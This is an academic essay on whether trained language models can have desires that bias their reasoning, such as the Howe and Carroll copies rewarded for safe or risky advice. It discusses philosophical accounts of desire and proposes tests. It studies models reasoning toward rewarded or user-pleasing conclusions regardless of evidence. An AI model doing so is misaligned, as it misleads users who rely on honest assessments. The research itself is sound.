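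Mirtaheri and Belkin also leave open whether the features their probes use cause the switch. Researchers could test this by changing those activations directly and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the features could still represent either a belief or a wish, since both can cause answers. To tell them apart, the researchers would need a hint that carries no evidence. For example, the prompt could say that the user hopes the answer is B but knows nothing about the subject. A model that reasons only from evidence should ignore this, but one that has learned to favour welcome answers should choose B more often. Researchers could then repeat the test with a sentence that mentions B without saying that anyone wants it, to measure how much of the effect comes from the mention alone.

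Such probes would be most informative on models whose training is known, such as Howe and Carroll's oppositely trained copies. Researchers could look for activations that predict each copy's recommendation before it writes anything, then check whether altering those activations changes the recommendation without changing the model's estimates of the odds. If it did, the activations would steer the reasoning toward a conclusion other than through those estimates, though whether they amounted to a desire would depend on what a desire requires.

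## What would count as a want in a trained model

Howe and Carroll rewarded one copy of Llama for recommending safe options and another for recommending risky ones. Whether either copy came to want what it recommended depends on what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about that.

When people want something, several things usually happen together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, enjoys the thought of it, keeps thinking about it and considers it a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these is the desire itself and which are only its usual effects. Which theory is right rarely matters for people, but it could matter for a model, which might have some of these features without the others.

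### Five accounts of desire

The most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to bring something about. The simplest version of this theory counts too many things as desires, since a person who stutters is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. The philosopher Michael Smith therefore holds that someone who wants a thing is disposed to do whatever they believe will bring it about.

An experimenter could apply this to Howe and Carroll's cautious copy by telling it that the user always does the opposite of what it recommends. If the copy wants the user to end up with the safe option, it should now recommend the risky one. If it still recommends the safe option, the recommendation looks more like a habit than a want, though a small model might just lose track of the instruction. The copy might also want only to reach that conclusion, whatever the user does with it, which would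 need a different test. The forum post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* similarly argues that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) distinguishes theories that define desire by action, by pleasure and by reward-based learning, and defends the last. On his account, to want tea is to use representations of tea to drive this learning, so that getting tea strengthens whatever led to it. Action and pleasure are only common effects of desire. The theory implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still want sunny days, which critics find hard to accept.

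This account seems to suit a model in training, because reward changes what the model does. But in Howe and Carroll's experiment, a separate program checked each recommendation and awarded the point, so the training could work even if the model did not represent the safe option as a reward. The account fits better if the scoring program counts as part of the system.

Once training stops, reward no longer changes the model's weights. Any desire of this kind would then vanish, even though the model would keep giving the same answers. A defender could reply that models also learn within a prompt, as Claude v1.3 did in the slot-machine games. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give a similar reply to critics who think a model with frozen weights can't change its beliefs. But a model normally loses what it learned this way when the conversation ends, so any desire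 that depends on it would be short-lived.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, bases a system's goals on its history of learning, so a model could keep a goal after training stops. He argues that reinforcement learning can give a system goals, but supervised learning, which shows the system the correct output for each input, cannot. A game-playing system's moves affect what it sees next, so it has to learn which moves lead to better results later, whereas an image classifier's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

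Butlin's example is a system that learns how many points to expect from each move. Suppose it expects 2 points to follow from a move, makes it, scores nothing, and reaches a position from which it expects 10. If it counts later points at 90% of their value, the error in its estimate is:

0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

The system therefore raises its estimate of the move's value, although the move itself earned no reward. Butlin thinks that systems that learn to act for the sake of the consequences are agents with goals.

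A model that reasons in writing is in a similar position, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input. Howe and Carroll's model earned no points for arguing for caution, but the argument may have made it more likely to go on to give the rewarded recommendation. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, Butlin later counted chatbots trained on human feedback as agents, though he had the reservation that their training rewards single replies and not whole conversations. He considered chatbots without that training borderline cases.

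Another view is that to want something is to judge it good. But rats seem to want to escape from cats without having any idea of goodness. The view also makes hot and cold explanations harder to distinguish, because a judgment is a kind of belief. We can still distinguish them by what the judgment is about. Bias is cold if it comes from a belief about the world, such as "The safe option will pay more." It is hot if it comes from a judgment that reaching a conclusion would be good whether or not the conclusion is true, such as "It would be good to conclude that the safe option will pay more."

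Galen Strawson ties desire to pleasure and displeasure, which he takes to require consciousness. On this account, if models feel nothing, they have no wants during training or afterwards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, object that someone could want to do their duty even if doing it gave them no pleasure. Other philosophers think pleasure is what people usually feel when they get what they want, in which case it can't be the want itself.

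On Daniel Dennett's account, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain it, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. The account requires neither feelings nor any particular internal state. To avoid giving desires to thermometers, Dennett adds that treating the system as a rational agent must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. Saying that the cautious copy wants the user to be safe explains little if "it recommends safe options" predicts the same answers. Attributing the desire would explain more if it also predicted what the copy does when the user reverses its advice.

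| What a desire is | Model with fixed weights | Model still in training |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about | Has one if it changes its methods when the usual ones would fail | Same test, but each update may change the desire |
| A role in reward-based learning | Has none, unless learning within a prompt counts | May have one if its own representations drive the learning |
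| A judgment that something is good | Has one if it represents the thing as good | Same test, but training may create or remove the judgment |
| A felt pull | Has one only if it has feelings | Has one only if it has feelings |
| Whatever state best explains behaviour | Has one if assuming a desire improves predictions | Same test, but one desire may not fit every version of the model |

The most useful notion for research on motivated reasoning is a functional want, an internal state that steers thought and action as a desire would, whether or not the system feels anything. This standard is stricter than Dennett's because it requires a state that researchers could find and change, but looser than Strawson's because they wouldn't have to settle whether the model is conscious.

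### Desires or role-play

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that some AI systems already have desires according to almost every theory of desire. Their main example is a language agent, which combines a language model with a program that stores memories, plans and goals as text. Joon Sung Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the agent's desire with a sentence in its memory. They accept that this sentence wouldn't count as a desire if desires require feelings and the agent has none.

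In Smallville, the desire belongs to the whole agent, and someone wrote it into the system as a sentence. If that sentence is replaced, the same language model will produce a different plan. Smallville therefore shows how a system could have a functional want without showing that the model inside it has one. Similarly, So's profit objective belonged to the company in the prompt.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, gives a reason to think that models themselves have beliefs, desires and intentions. Models can use new names to refer to things, and Lederman and Mahowald find this easier to explain by attributing such states to models than by describing the models' inner workings. They conclude that anyone who thinks Dennett's approach might be right should become more confident that models have these states.

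Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think models represent the world, but leave open whether models have desires, mainly because a small change to a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to attribute a lasting goal to it. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own desires. Another is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads to different behaviour with different users. If the second reply is right, a model might reason toward whatever conclusion each user seemed to hope for, and researchers who averaged its answers over many users could miss the bias entirely.

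In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warns that words such as "believes" encourage people to see models as more human than they are. He and two colleagues later described what models do as role-play. An actor playing a jealous husband may argue passionately that his wife is unfaithful, but we wouldn't infer that the actor wants to believe it.

Role-play causes trouble for Dennett's approach. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes two people, Roberta and Callum, playing characters in a game. The best way to predict what the characters will do is to consider their beliefs and desires, which makes them candidates for having minds, though the paper gives reasons to resist this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a requirement that excludes such cases. According to the lecture slides, a thing has no mind of its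 own if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This rules out puppets and characters in novels.

The requirement doesn't help someone who thinks that language models only play roles and want nothing. A character in a novel fails it because an author wanted the character to act that way. If a model's characters fail it for the same reason, the model must have wants of its own, such as wanting to play the part well. A sceptic would have to say that the model just continues text as such a character would, with nobody playing the role.

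Butlin accepts that agents like those in Smallville have goals, but denies that having a goal is enough for having a desire. His example, from the philosopher Warren Quinn, is a man who turns on every radio he sees but sees no value in doing so. According to the slides, Butlin adds two conditions for a desire. The system must use the desire in practical reasoning, and it must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. The Smallville agents fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals. Howe and Carroll's copies probably fail it too, since a single reward taught them to favour one kind of answer and nothing made them weigh it against other aims. The second condition is debatable, though, because it may describe only how people acquire their desires rather than desire in general.

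Other sceptics think that models have very little that counts as wanting. *Desire homuncularism* compares their goals to a thermostat's and quotes Keith Frankish, who calls models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot but want nothing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds no strong evidence that models have the forms of agency people attribute to them.

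### What models report about their own motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, how motivated they were to do about 1,300 tasks. The models gave high ratings to many coding tasks and low ratings to repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion. They gave similar answers when asked the same question twice (an average correlation of 0.88).

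The models also did the tasks, and a language model graded the results. The table gives the correlations with the models' ratings of their motivation.

| | Rating given before the task | Rating given after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Apparent effort | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Length of answer | 0.18 | 0.30 |

These correlations are modest. One of 0.33 means that the ratings account for about 11% of the variation in quality. The ratings that models gave afterwards may have correlated more closely with the results because the model's answer was still in its input. A model can infer from its own short, careless answer that it was unmotivated, as Bem thought people do.

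Nahum and colleagues gave the models 1,500 pairs of tasks and told them to choose one from each pair and do it. The models tended to choose the task they had rated more highly in a separate session. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points out of 100 higher than the other. The researchers stopped the model once it had named and briefly justified its choice, so they learned which task it would start but not whether it would keep working on it.

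They also added sentences to the prompts. Telling a model that a task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard reduced its reported motivation, made it avoid the task and lowered its effort. But the model could have taken "no point in trying hard" as an instruction. Offering it $1,000 raised its reported motivation without reliably improving its work.

The study shows that the models' reports contain some information about what they will do, but not that a want produced both the report and the behaviour. A model may rate a task low because it can't do it, and then do it badly for the same reason. The models' explanations of their low ratings support this, since they often included words such as "illegal" and "capable" as well as "tedious".

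Some of the reports may also come from human writing. Nahum and colleagues asked people how motivated a typical person would be to do 60 of the tasks, and their answers correlated at 0.47 with the models' own ratings. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people expected of a human but not of an AI system.

Researchers could test whether the reports contain information specific to the model that gives them by having a second model rate the tasks and using its ratings to predict the first model's choices. If these predictions were as good as those from the first model's own ratings, the reports would probably reflect general knowledge about the tasks. Nahum and colleagues make no claim about internal states. Even a want of the kind they studied wouldn't be a directional goal, because a model could be eager to review a drug trial without caring whether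 the drug works.

### Four explanations and how to test them

Suppose a model reads mixed evidence about a drug and keeps concluding that the drug works. The model may have a learned prior, because most similar drugs in its training data worked. The prompt may begin with an enthusiastic press release, which makes further praise likely through context carry-over. The model may be imitating the many advocates in its training data who find fault with unwelcome trials. Or earlier training may have rewarded favourable conclusions and created a trained pull, a tendency to reason toward a conclusion regardless of how probable the model thinks it is.

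Five tests could help to separate these explanations. First, an experimenter could choose drugs that the model gives a 50% chance of working before it sees any evidence. If it then reads two equally strong trials with opposite results, its estimate should stay at about 50%. Second, someone other than the model could write the opening of its reasoning and argue that the drug fails. Third, the experimenter could invent a new kind of product. The fourth test is to train another copy of the model with the reward reversed, and the fifth is to reward only accurate estimates of how likely a drug is to work, instead of rewarding conclusions.

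The predictions in the table follow from the four definitions, not from experiments.

| Test | Learned prior | Context carry-over | Imitation of how people argue | Trained pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the priors | Bias disappears | Bias remains if earlier text takes a side | Bias remains if the prompt calls for an advocate | Bias remains |
| Another author supplies opposing text | Little change, unless the text is good evidence | Model adopts the text's side | Depends on whose part the model takes | Model argues its way back to the favoured conclusion |
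| Use an unfamiliar scenario | Bias weakens, unless the belief is very general | Bias remains | Bias weakens, unless the style of argument still fits | Bias remains if the model can tell which conclusion training favoured |
| Reverse the reward | Bias reverses only if reward created the belief | Bias reverses only if the model's first answer does | Bias reverses only if the model starts to imitate the other side | Bias reverses |
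| Reward accurate estimates | Bias shrinks as estimates improve | Little change, unless the model learns to ignore the text | Little change, unless the model starts to imitate a careful expert | Estimates improve, but at first the model still argues for the old conclusion |

No single test is enough to identify a want. Reversing the reward, as Howe and Carroll did, would reverse a belief learned from it as well as a want. Matching priors should expose such a belief, unless the bias has already distorted the estimates the experimenter uses to match them. An unfamiliar scenario is a weak test of imitation, because an advocate's usual tricks, such as demanding more research, work for almost any product.

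The accuracy test is the best way to tell a mistaken belief from a pull, but Kunda's review suggests two difficulties. First, the studies of accuracy goals that Kunda found most persuasive involved people with no reason to prefer one answer, so they don't show what happens when someone also has a directional goal. Second, wanting to be accurate helps only people who know a better way to reason and can use it. If a model stayed biased after training for accuracy, it might have a pull, or it might not have learned how to weigh trials.

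In the experiments Kunda reviewed, giving people a reason to be accurate reduced bias only if they had it before they saw the evidence. An experimenter could test a model the same way, by putting a reason to be accurate before or after the evidence in the prompt. If it reduced bias only when it came first, the bias would probably come from how the model processes the evidence and not just from how it states its conclusion.

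The explanations can also be true together. Reward may determine a model's first answer, carry-over may keep the rest of its reasoning consistent with that answer, and the model may have learned its excuses from human writing. Kunda suggested a similar combination in people, in which a wish might only determine which question they ask.

### Does a wish need a feeling?

Someone might argue that these tests are unnecessary because models feel nothing and therefore have no wishes, so a cold explanation of their bias must be right.

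This assumes that models have no feelings, which nobody has established. It also assumes that desires require feelings, which follows from Strawson's account but not from the others. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a rival account that defines desire by how it works with belief to produce action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that if aliens contacted us, we could plausibly learn what they wanted without knowing whether they were conscious. Strawson could reply that we would only be assuming they had desires.

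Even if Strawson is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument also assumes that every bias comes from either a felt wish or a cold process. A trained pull that isn't a wish still isn't a belief or any other part of a cold explanation. A model with such a pull could argue for a conclusion it considered improbable, and correcting its beliefs wouldn't fix that.

A more modest version of the argument, like the one critics of motivated reasoning made in the 1970s, is only that cold explanations are simpler and should be the starting point. But in Howe and Carroll's models, the reward isn't an extra assumption, because the researchers chose it. They don't know whether it created a belief, a motivational pull or something else, and simplicity alone doesn't favour the belief.

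### Is a trained pull a directional goal?

The opposite argument uses Kunda's broad definition of motivation, which covers any preference about the outcome of reasoning. A trained tendency toward one outcome would seem to be a directional goal, so a model with that tendency would be engaged in motivated reasoning.

A system can favour an outcome without preferring it. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high favours heavier readings, but it has no preference about them. Kunda left open how the mind represents motives, but that doesn't mean everything that biases an answer is a motive.

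The argument also assumes that the pull works as Kunda describes, by leading the model to build a reasonable case for the favoured conclusion. Howe and Carroll's copy that favoured immediate rewards excused one choice by writing that it might not need the larger reward in a year. An experimenter could test the assumption by stating in the question that the copy will certainly need the money then. A model with only a verbal habit would repeat the excuse or skip the argument, while one with a directional goal should look for a better argument.

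The experimenter could then make waiting more and more attractive, until the larger reward was a hundred times the smaller one and arrived the next day. One of Kunda's motivated reasoners would eventually run out of plausible arguments for taking the money now and accept that waiting is better. If the model still recommended taking the money now, it would have a trained pull but not a directional goal in Kunda's sense, because its reasoning would no longer affect its answer.
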